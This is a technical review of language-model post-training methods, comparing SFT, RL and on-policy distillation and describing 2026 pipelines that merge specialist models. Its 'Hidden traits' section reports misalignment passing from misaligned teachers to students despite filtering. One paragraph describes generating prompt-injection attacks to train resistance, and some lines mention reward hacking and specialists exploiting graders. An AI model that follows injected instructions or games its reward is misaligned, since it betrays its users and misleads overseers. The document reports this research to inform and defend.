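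Some of the measured generalisation may only reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. One SFT model scored 1.1%, far below random guessing, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse most of its answers.

"SFT memorises" therefore fairly describes long training on narrow data with fixed prompts, but not SFT in general. RL has an advantage in practice because the model keeps producing new responses, whereas an SFT developer has to collect varied responses in advance. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, the best SFT dataset took 90% of its responses from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. Training on it beat RL, but the dataset could only be made after running RL.

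### Forgetting old skills

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task at a time and measured the average change in performance on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the responses used for SFT. Each table cell gives the gain on the new task, then the loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

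| New task | Llama 8B, SFT | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same trade-off after training dozens of models with different settings on mathematics, science questions and tool use.

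Several differences between RL and SFT could explain why RL causes less forgetting, and the two groups tested them separately. Learning from failures doesn't explain it. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model only on its own fresh correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and it kept its old skills about as well as with GRPO. Training with SimPO, which penalises wrong answers but uses stored responses from other sources, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The KL penalty doesn't explain it either. Shenfeld and colleagues used none, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. When Chen's group replaced GRPO with a simpler algorithm that had no baseline, the models learned less but still forgot little.

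The remaining factor is where the samples come from and how recent they are. Chen and colleagues found that the model still forgot a great deal when they collected correct responses from the starting model once and used them for SFT. When they collected new responses at the start of each pass, the model forgot little or nothing and matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task. Developers can therefore get most of the benefit without generating new text for every update.

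Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the benefit to how far training moves a model. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, accepting any digit of the right parity as an answer. Suppose that, given a picture of a 4, the starting network assigns a probability of 0.50 to "4", 0.10 to "2" and 0.40 to the odd digits combined. RL can reach perfect accuracy by cutting the odd digits' probability to zero and keeping the 5-to-1 ratio between "4" and "2", which gives them probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence from the starting network, averaged over the new probabilities, is then ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, the minimum for any perfectly accurate solution. SFT on labels that are always "2" is just as accurate, but its KL divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

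In this toy task, KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of parameter change explained 34% to 58%. In language models, KL explained 71%. SFT on the labels closest to the starting network caused even less forgetting than RL in the toy task. SFT can therefore protect old skills too, but on-policy training tends to find a nearby solution without the developer having to know one.

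Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own initial responses moved by 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points, while one trained on the larger model's responses moved by 9.2 nats and lost only 11.9. KL helps predict forgetting but doesn't fully determine it. In a simulation by the same group, RL also damaged old behaviour when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

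### Restoring skills from an earlier checkpoint

A developer may need SFT anyway, because RL is poor at teaching new facts. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. It trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, alone or mixed with 30% chat data. Qwen3-8B itself had written the chat responses, to reinforce its existing behaviour. The company then ran OPD on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

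| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions (IF-eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The mixed model after OPD | 41% | 83% |

OPD recovered four of the six points that the mixed model had lost in instruction following. The model's score on the documents also rose, although the OPD prompts were unrelated to them. It may have become better at using what it had already learned. When trained with LoRA, the model still lost instruction-following ability and learned less from the documents.

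Li and colleagues used the same procedure in their backwards distillation experiments, where it erased a student's RL gains. The document knowledge probably survived here because the prompts covered only chat, whereas theirs covered the skill that RL had taught. The choice of prompts matters a great deal when a developer uses an old checkpoint as the teacher.

Every mixture of documents and chat lowered the IF-eval score, even 100% chat data. In a more direct test, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B with SFT on the model's own unfiltered responses. Its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate, even though such data should, on average, leave the model unchanged.

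The company's explanation is that a finite batch never exactly matches the model's probabilities. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. An SFT update on a sampled "yes" raises that token's logit by 0.4 times the step size, and an update on a sampled "no" lowers it by 0.6 times the step size. These updates average to zero, but each batch still moves the model a little. As the model moves, its old responses become off-policy data. In OPD with an identical teacher, every advantage is log(0.6/0.6), or zero, so the model doesn't change. If the student drifts to 0.7, the teacher's grades push it back toward 0.6.

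This may also explain why SFT on the starting model's own correct responses caused more forgetting than expected. In theory, those responses describe the nearest perfect solution, so training on them should cause very little forgetting. But Chen and colleagues sampled only five responses per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice, so the model was fitting particular texts instead of the full distribution.

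Thinking Machines also suggests that skills learned through RL are fragile because RL changes only a small part of the network. Shenfeld and colleagues found that these changes are sparse because the usual 16-bit number format rounds very small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, the same RL run performed equally well and its changes were no longer sparse.

### Is the base model a ceiling for RL?

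The debate turns on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, researchers usually draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct responses out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one 50% of the time and the harder one 2%. After RL, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

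| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 57% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, programming and problems with images, the RL-trained models were ahead at small k, but the starting models overtook them at larger k. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. During one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version solved.

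Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so the group read the reasoning behind rare successes. On a set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. Programming tests are also hard to pass by guessing. Raising the RL model's sampling temperature, which makes its responses more varied, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

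Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit those of current RL models. Because a language model gives every possible text some probability, this finding applies only to particular runs and values of k. Using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, and they leave open whether much larger RL runs would overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum can exceed the base model's abilities.

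RL could let a model solve problems that its base model almost never solves by making each step more reliable. Suppose a problem has six steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.03%. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the model solves the hard problem 4.7% of the time and its pass@256 is almost 100%. Because the base model could already do every step some of the time, whether to call this a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition. A developer mainly needs to know whether the training problems include steps that the model sometimes gets right.

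### Is the teacher a ceiling for distillation?

Yue and colleagues found that distillation could widen coverage. R1-Distill-7B had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k shown. But that model was trained by SFT on a much larger model's responses, so the result may not carry over to OPD. Thinking Machines describes SFT as adding support for new tokens, and reverse-KL methods as selecting among tokens the student already produces. Dong and colleagues' experiment fits this description, because OPD barely changed their student's pass@64.

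OPD is also limited by its teacher. Its loss reaches zero when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher, and the two then score the same. A student that doesn't fully match the teacher can happen to score higher, but the loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

The most direct way to help a student outperform its teacher is to add a reward, as Ye and colleagues did by running RL after OPD. A student can also learn from the change that RL made to a teacher. Feng and colleagues used this method to improve a larger student with a weaker teacher.

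The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests a way to extend that change beyond the teacher's own level. If π_ref is the teacher before RL and π_T is the teacher after it, the student's target could be

$$\pi_{\text{target}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

When λ is 1, the target is the teacher, and when λ is 2, it is the policy that RL would have reached with half the KL penalty. In the earlier example, RL with β at 0.5 raised a success rate from 25% to 71%, and setting λ to 2 would raise it to about 95%. This assumes that the teacher's RL reached its optimum and that the reward was right. A larger λ would also amplify any reward hacking. Developers have also merged several specialist teachers into one student that outperforms some of those teachers.

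### Hidden traits

A student can pick up traits from its teacher that have nothing to do with the task. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, through a prompt or fine-tuning.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated prompts.
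3. A student trains on these responses with SFT.
4. The researchers ask the student about subjects related to the trait.

In one of the original experiments, a teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. Other students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had filtered the data. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in the network's internal activity that reproduces the teacher's bias.

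Abilities can also pass from teacher to student this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary questions picked up some of this ability, even though everything related to the network had been filtered out.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OPD is safer because the student never trains on the teacher's text. The teachers had been fine-tuned to give bad medical or sports responses. The students started from the same model before that fine-tuning, and trained on either a broad set of harmless prompts or mathematics problems. The table gives the share of test responses that were coherent but misaligned, meaning unsafe, false or unhelpful.

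| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| OPD | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model scored 6.7% and the teachers 83.3%. Some of the broad prompts asked for advice, and a bad adviser's token grades on those could reveal its preferences fairly directly. The mathematics result is therefore better evidence of hidden transfer. It is much smaller than the result on the broad prompts, but still well above the original model's rate. In another test, the teacher supplied its probabilities on published solutions that it hadn't written, and the student still reached 21.8%.

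Askin and colleagues removed misaligned student responses before each OPD update, discarding 15% to 20% of all responses, but the students ended up just as misaligned. The misalignment passes through the teacher's grades, so inspecting the student's text is not enough to stop the transfer. OPD from an aligned teacher brought misaligned students back close to normal, again on prompts unrelated to safety.

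RL can also transmit traits if a model does the grading. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, each given a single score by a judge model, and acquired the judge's hidden trait. A program that checks answers has no such trait to pass on, but it can still reward the wrong behaviour.

OPD works best with a teacher that resembles the student, but that resemblance also makes hidden traits easier to transmit. Testing the teacher helps only if the developer knows what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to detect and block the transfer without knowing the trait in advance.

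## How developers combine the stages in full pipelines

By 2026, several developers of open-weight models were using all three families in one pipeline. SFT comes first, then RL trains separate specialist models in domains such as mathematics and coding, and finally OPD combines the specialists' skills in a single model. Developers built up this pipeline gradually, adding stages to fix problems with earlier recipes.

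### From two stages to many

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established the order of SFT followed by RL. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by contractors, then applied RLHF using contractors' rankings of the model's responses. People can often rank responses more easily than they can write excellent ones, so RL could improve the model beyond the contractors' demonstrations.

DeepSeek-R1 (2025) went through SFT and RL twice, and programs computed much of the reward. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models also had two SFT stages and two RL stages. Repeating all four stages for every smaller model would have taken a lot of compute, so the Qwen team trained the smaller ones with off-policy distillation followed by OPD. OPD needed about a tenth as many GPU hours as RL.

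Qwen used OPD to move skills from large models to small ones. The 2026 pipelines use it to combine models of the same size, because a single RL run becomes harder to manage as the number of task types grows. NVIDIA explains that with many task types, each supplies only a few samples per batch, which weakens its learning signal. The main RL run for Nemotron 3 Ultra used batches of 512 prompts. If 20 task types shared a batch equally, each would get about 26 prompts, and some of those would give GRPO no signal.

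Different tasks also need different training settings. A mathematics rollout is one response with a quick check at the end, while NVIDIA's software agent can take up to 200 turns before the hidden tests run. Ma and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University add that when one domain in a shared run needs new settings, the developer has to restart training for every domain.

For DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with RL, fine-tuned one model on their outputs and then ran RL on that model with a mixture of tasks. For DeepSeek-V4, it replaced the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation.

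| Model | Sequence | Purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT → RL | Improve on the demonstrations by using rankings |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT → RL → SFT → RL | Combine strong reasoning with readable text and general skills |
| Smaller Qwen3 models (2025) | Off-policy distillation → OPD | Avoid a full RL run for each small model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | RL specialists → SFT on their outputs → mixed RL | Develop each skill separately |
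| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | SFT and RL for each specialist → OPD | Combine the specialists without mixed RL |

### Xiaomi's comparison of ways to merge specialists

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) works as follows in Xiaomi's version:

1. SFT on a broad mixture of data produces a shared starting model.
2. Separate RL runs turn copies of this model into specialists, one for each domain.
3. A fresh copy of the starting model becomes the student and writes responses to prompts from every domain.
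4. The specialist in each prompt's domain grades the response token by token, and the student trains on the grades.

Only one specialist grades each response, so adding specialists doesn't increase the amount of grading.

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with five alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion for each token. The domains were competition mathematics, following instructions and software repair. Every method began from the same SFT model. For each domain, the score is

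$$\frac{\text{merged model} - \text{SFT model}}{\text{specialist} - \text{SFT model}}$$

so 0 means no improvement on the SFT model and 1 means the specialist's level.

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Mixed RL | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Merging weights by task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
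| SFT on the specialists' outputs | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential RL | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Averaging weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

Mixed RL trains one model on prompts from all three domains at once. Because the domains share parameters, an update that helps one can hurt another. Mixed RL produced the most even results of the five alternatives but fell short of each domain's specialist.

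Sequential RL trains a model on one domain after another, in this case instruction following, then mathematics, then software. Accuracy in mathematics fell during the software stage, so RL can damage earlier skills even though it usually causes less forgetting than SFT. Training is also more likely to become unstable at some point in a long sequence.

A student trained by SFT on the specialists' outputs matched the specialist at following instructions but did much worse at software repair. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the student not being trained on its own mistakes. The weak software result fits this explanation, because a repair in this experiment can take up to 50 turns and an early mistake can affect later ones.

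Merging weights needs no further training. If θ₀ is the starting model and φ_i is specialist i, the merged model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\phi_i - \theta_0)$$

Averaging three specialists sets each coefficient α to 1/3. If RL on mathematics raised a parameter by 0.06 and the other two runs left it unchanged, the average would raise it by only 0.02. Task arithmetic lets the developer choose a larger coefficient, such as 0.8, which would raise the parameter by 0.048. But when two specialists move a parameter in opposite directions, their changes partly cancel whatever the coefficients. The large difference between the two merged models also shows that the choice of coefficients matters a lot.

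MOPD's lead over mixed RL is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, MOPD solved 50.4% of 500 problems and mixed RL solved 48.8%, a difference of eight problems. Those eight account for 0.035 of MOPD's 0.055 lead in the average score. Each model attempted each problem only once, and a score near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. In mathematics, mixed RL scored higher on AIME 2025 (52.7% to 51.5%) and MOPD scored higher on AIME 2026 (65.3% to 63.8%). Xiaomi, which developed MOPD and uses it in its own models, chose the settings for the competing methods. The experiment is better evidence against simple averaging, and against sequential RL in mathematics, than for MOPD over mixed RL.

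Ma and colleagues also describe MOPD as more efficient. It approached the specialists' level after about 25,000 samples for instructions and 30,000 for software, whereas mixed RL needed all of its 150,000 to 180,000 samples in each domain. However, training each specialist had already taken 150,000 to 175,000 samples, so the whole MOPD pipeline used more samples than mixed RL. Its practical advantage is that different teams can train the specialists at the same time, each with its own rewards and settings, and a failed run delays only one specialist.

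In a second round, Xiaomi used the merged student as the starting point for new mathematics and instruction specialists, then distilled those specialists back into the student. The student's average rose from 0.937 to 0.986, while the new specialists reached 1.030. Xiaomi also applied MOPD to MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The merged model scored 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than its teachers on five of seven benchmarks, and 0.8 and 2.2 points lower on the other two.

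### DeepSeek-V4: more than ten teachers

DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each specialist starts from the base model and goes through SFT on data from its domain, then GRPO with rewards designed for that domain. The domains include mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. More than ten specialists then teach one student, which trains to lower a weighted sum of reverse KLs:

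$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

Here π_{E_i} is specialist i, and DeepSeek sets its weight w_i mostly by how important the specialist is.

DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with different length penalties and different limits on how much text they could process during RL. It then merged them into one model that can answer immediately, reason at length or reason with maximum effort. The modes differ in response format, and maximum effort also uses an added instruction. On HMMT February 2026, a mathematics competition, the larger model scored 31.7% without reasoning, 94.0% with long reasoning and 95.2% with maximum effort.

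More than ten teachers of this size don't fit in GPU memory together, so DeepSeek keeps them in shared storage and loads each one when needed. Hardware failures and more urgent jobs can also interrupt rollouts. Restarting interrupted responses from the beginning would bias training towards short responses, which are more likely to finish without an interruption. For example, if the chance of interruption were 5% for every 1,000 tokens, 95% of 1,000-token responses would finish without one, but only 36% of 20,000-token responses would. DeepSeek's system instead saves each token as the model generates it and resumes from the last saved token.

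DeepSeek says OPD avoids the performance loss that often comes with merging weights or mixed RL. But the company doesn't compare DeepSeek-V4 with a version trained by mixed RL. It also gives no scores for its specialists, so outsiders can't calculate how much of each specialist's skill the student kept.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra: two rounds of merging

NVIDIA kept the mixed RL stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra and added OPD after it. The full sequence is:

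SFT → mixed RL → light SFT warm-up → OPD from specialists → refreshed specialists → OPD

A final stage trains a small extra part of the network that drafts several tokens ahead. This makes the model faster without changing its main weights.

The specialists have very different histories.

| Specialist | How NVIDIA trained it |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | SFT on agent data, RL on single turns, then RL on complete repairs |
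| Terminal use | RL on single turns from expert trajectories, for tasks lasting up to an hour |
| Search | SFT on searches that discard old results when the context fills up |
| Chat | Several rounds of RL from a judge model, each with new data aimed at remaining weaknesses |
| Instructions and factuality | RL that also encourages the model to decline to answer when unsure |
| General reasoning | SFT on 40 billion tokens, then RL mainly on subjects such as the humanities |
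| Competitive programming | Further RL on the general reasoning specialist |

Another specialist learned to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a support ticket that contains an instruction to change a record. NVIDIA created hard examples by having one model rewrite each hidden instruction until another model followed it, and kept only the successful attacks. A program then checked whether the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted. This check gives a clear reward without a judge model, but it doesn't cover every way an agent could respond to an attack.

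For domains without a specialist, NVIDIA used the model from the mixed RL stage as the teacher. This pulls the student back towards its earlier behaviour if training on other domains changes that behaviour. After the first round, NVIDIA trained new versions of the chat, tool-use, software and office-work specialists from the improved student, added the programming specialist, and reused several first-round teachers.

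The table gives the scores after each stage. The last column is the share of the specialist's lead over the mixed-RL model that the final student recovered.

| Benchmark | SFT | Mixed RL | First OPD | Second OPD | Specialist | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 117% |
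| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPVal (professional work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| OmniScience (avoiding false answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
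| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

Mixed RL raised the average score on the 11 benchmarks by 12.1 points, the first OPD round by 8.1 and the second by 1.2. The first round's gain includes the effect of the SFT warm-up, which made a large difference on some agent tasks, so not all of it came from OPD. In the second round, the GDPVal score didn't change and the LiveCodeBench score fell by a point, even with a new programming specialist.

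The recovery percentages are hard to compare directly because the specialists' leads vary in size. On Multi-Challenge the specialist led by 3.0 points, so a half-point change in the student's score changes the recovery figure by 17 percentage points. On Terminal Bench the specialist led by 5.5 points and the student gained 9.5. NVIDIA found that the student did much better than the specialist on data-science tasks, and suggests that the student learned useful habits from the office-work teacher. If so, merging can give a student a combination of skills that no single teacher has.

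The largest gain after SFT was on OmniScience, where the model had to avoid giving false answers. The student could already decline to answer, and the teacher mainly had to change when it did so. The student recovered much less of the teacher's lead on Humanity's Last Exam, where NVIDIA thinks that lead depended on reasoning the student rarely produced.

NVIDIA doesn't report a run that continued mixed RL instead, using the same compute as the specialists and OPD. The stage scores therefore show that the extra stages helped, but not that they were the best use of that compute.

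NVIDIA has published a guide and data for training part of the pipeline. In the guide's settings, the main RL run used 1,024 GPUs, with 688 generating text, 256 updating the model and 80 running the task environments. The runs for individual teachers used 256 to 512 GPUs. The guide covers one OPD round with a small group of teachers, because NVIDIA hasn't released the specialists or the student from the first round. Other developers can examine how each step works but can't reproduce the finished model.

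### Other 2026 pipelines

The Korean company Upstage used a similar sequence for a model with 250 billion parameters. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, mixed RL on mostly scientific and mathematical tasks, and twelve specialists trained with SFT and RL. The specialists cover reasoning, tools and agent work, and preferences and safety. Upstage then combined them using OPD over the full vocabulary.

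Upstage left task rewards out of the final stage, which lets it use one rollout per prompt. If GRPO needed eight rollouts per prompt, the same number of rollouts would cover eight times as many prompts. Upstage also argues that the specialists' probabilities already reflect the rewards they trained on, and that the student has no grader to exploit in the final stage. However, a specialist may have learned to exploit a grader during its own RL, and OPD could pass that behavior on to the student. Upstage accepts that leaving out task rewards makes the student less likely to surpass its teachers, because the goal was to match them.

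Upstage's training objective contains no reward, and neither do the published OPD objectives for DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, although Upstage presents this as a departure from earlier recipes. Upstage reports that training was stable but gives no scores for the twelve specialists. Solar Open 2 solved 70.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 15.4% for Solar Open 1. Upstage also changed the model's size, architecture and data, so the increase can't be attributed to MOPD alone.

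The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5 (2026) with RL on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use. After that, it used on-policy distillation to restore skills that later stages had weakened, with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. Thinking Machines used the same principle for its company assistant.

| Model | Sequence |
|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SFT → specialists → OPD |
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT and RL for each specialist → OPD |
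| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT → mixed RL → warm-up → OPD → refreshed specialists → OPD |
| Solar Open 2 | SFT → mixed RL → specialists → OPD |
| GLM-5 | SFT → RL in several stages → OPD from earlier checkpoints |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | SFT → OPD → RL |

Muse Glimmer's training ends with RL, so a reward can still improve the student after distillation. Ending with OPD makes more sense when the main aim is to combine skills already learned through RL.

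OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose far less than open-weight developers about how they train their strongest models. Their system cards mainly cover capabilities and safety tests, and describe post-training only in general terms. It isn't publicly known whether they use OPD to combine specialists into these models. Open-weight developers also omit some details. Upstage, for example, doesn't describe the data for its SFT and mixed RL stages.

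### Do SFT or RL specialists make better teachers?

The specialists in Xiaomi's comparison were all trained with RL, while NVIDIA used both SFT and RL. In *TRAIN4MERGE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of training method matters. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B with either SFT or RL on three kinds of task: using phone apps, solving geometry problems and locating items on a screen. They then picked SFT and RL teachers with similar scores and distilled each into a fresh copy of the original model.

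| Task | Original model | SFT teacher → its student | RL teacher → its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 17.7% | 22.8% → 19.9% | 23.4% → 24.2% |
| Geometry | 79.7% | 88.5% → 90.7% | 84.2% → 91.5% |
| Items on a screen | 65.2% | 68.2% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 71.2% |

The RL teacher produced the better student each time, even when it scored lower than the SFT teacher. The difference was clearest on phone apps, where each model made 351 attempts. The SFT teacher succeeded 80 times and its student 70, while the RL teacher succeeded 82 times and its student 85. On the other tasks, the students were less than a point apart. Each student's score is the highest it reached during training, which may exaggerate the results and help explain why several students beat their teachers.

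Huang and colleagues suggest that RL teachers are easier to learn from because they stay closer to the student's starting point. Overall, the RL teachers' parameters had changed only 20% to 37% as much as the SFT teachers' parameters. A third phone-app teacher, trained with SFT and then RL, fell between the other two.

| Phone-app teacher | Successes by teacher | Distance from original model | Successes by student |
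|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80 | 2.27 | 70 |
| SFT, then RL | 82 | 1.77 | 75 |
| RL | 82 | 0.53 | 85 |

This pattern supports the explanation, but three teachers on one task are too little evidence to establish it. Distance and training method also changed together, so something else about RL could be the cause.

The advantage shrank when the teachers from all three domains taught one student. The student with RL teachers averaged 60.0%, compared with 59.0% for the one with SFT teachers. It did better on phone apps and screen items but worse on geometry, where it scored 86.5% and the student with SFT teachers scored 89.7%.

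Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *No Pain, More Gain* when they merged both kinds of teacher into one 4-billion-parameter student. The teachers for medicine, law and tool use were trained with SFT, and those for finance and instruction following were trained with RL. The table shows the share of each teacher's lead that the student recovered.

| Domain | Teacher's training | OPD alone | SFT warm-up, then OPD | Iterative merging with OPD |
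|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | SFT | −4% | 39% | 63% |
| Law | SFT | 25% | 55% | 78% |
| Tool use | SFT | 4% | 43% | 104% |
| Finance | RL | 96% | 75% | 94% |
| Following instructions | RL | 93% | 83% | 95% |

OPD alone recovered almost all of the RL teachers' lead but very little of the SFT teachers' lead. Some of this difference may come from the subjects, since medicine and law depend heavily on knowledge the student may lack. The difference was usually smaller when Huang and colleagues compared both kinds of teacher on the same tasks.

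Developers can't always choose an RL teacher, because some domains lack a usable reward. To recover more from the SFT teachers, Kim and colleagues merged the teachers' weights into the student. They started with the average of the five teachers, which gives each a merging coefficient of 0.2. After every 25 OPD updates, they tested the student in each domain. If it had recovered 60% or less of a teacher's lead, they added 0.3 times the difference between that teacher's weights and the original model's. If the student falls short twice in a domain, that teacher's merging coefficients therefore total 0.8.

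This raised average recovery to 87%, compared with 59% for the SFT warm-up and 43% for OPD alone. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 76%, 47% and 35%. The repeated additions worked better than adding the same total amounts before OPD, which gave 79% on the larger model, or after it, which gave 23%.

Weight averaging produced a poor final model in Xiaomi's comparison, but it helped Kim and colleagues prepare the student for OPD. A model's score before OPD did not reliably predict its score afterwards. Kim and colleagues found that the teachers could continue the merged student's partial responses more successfully than those of the student prepared with SFT, even when the merged student scored no better. Their method adds and subtracts weights, so the teachers and student must have the same architecture and come from the same starting model.
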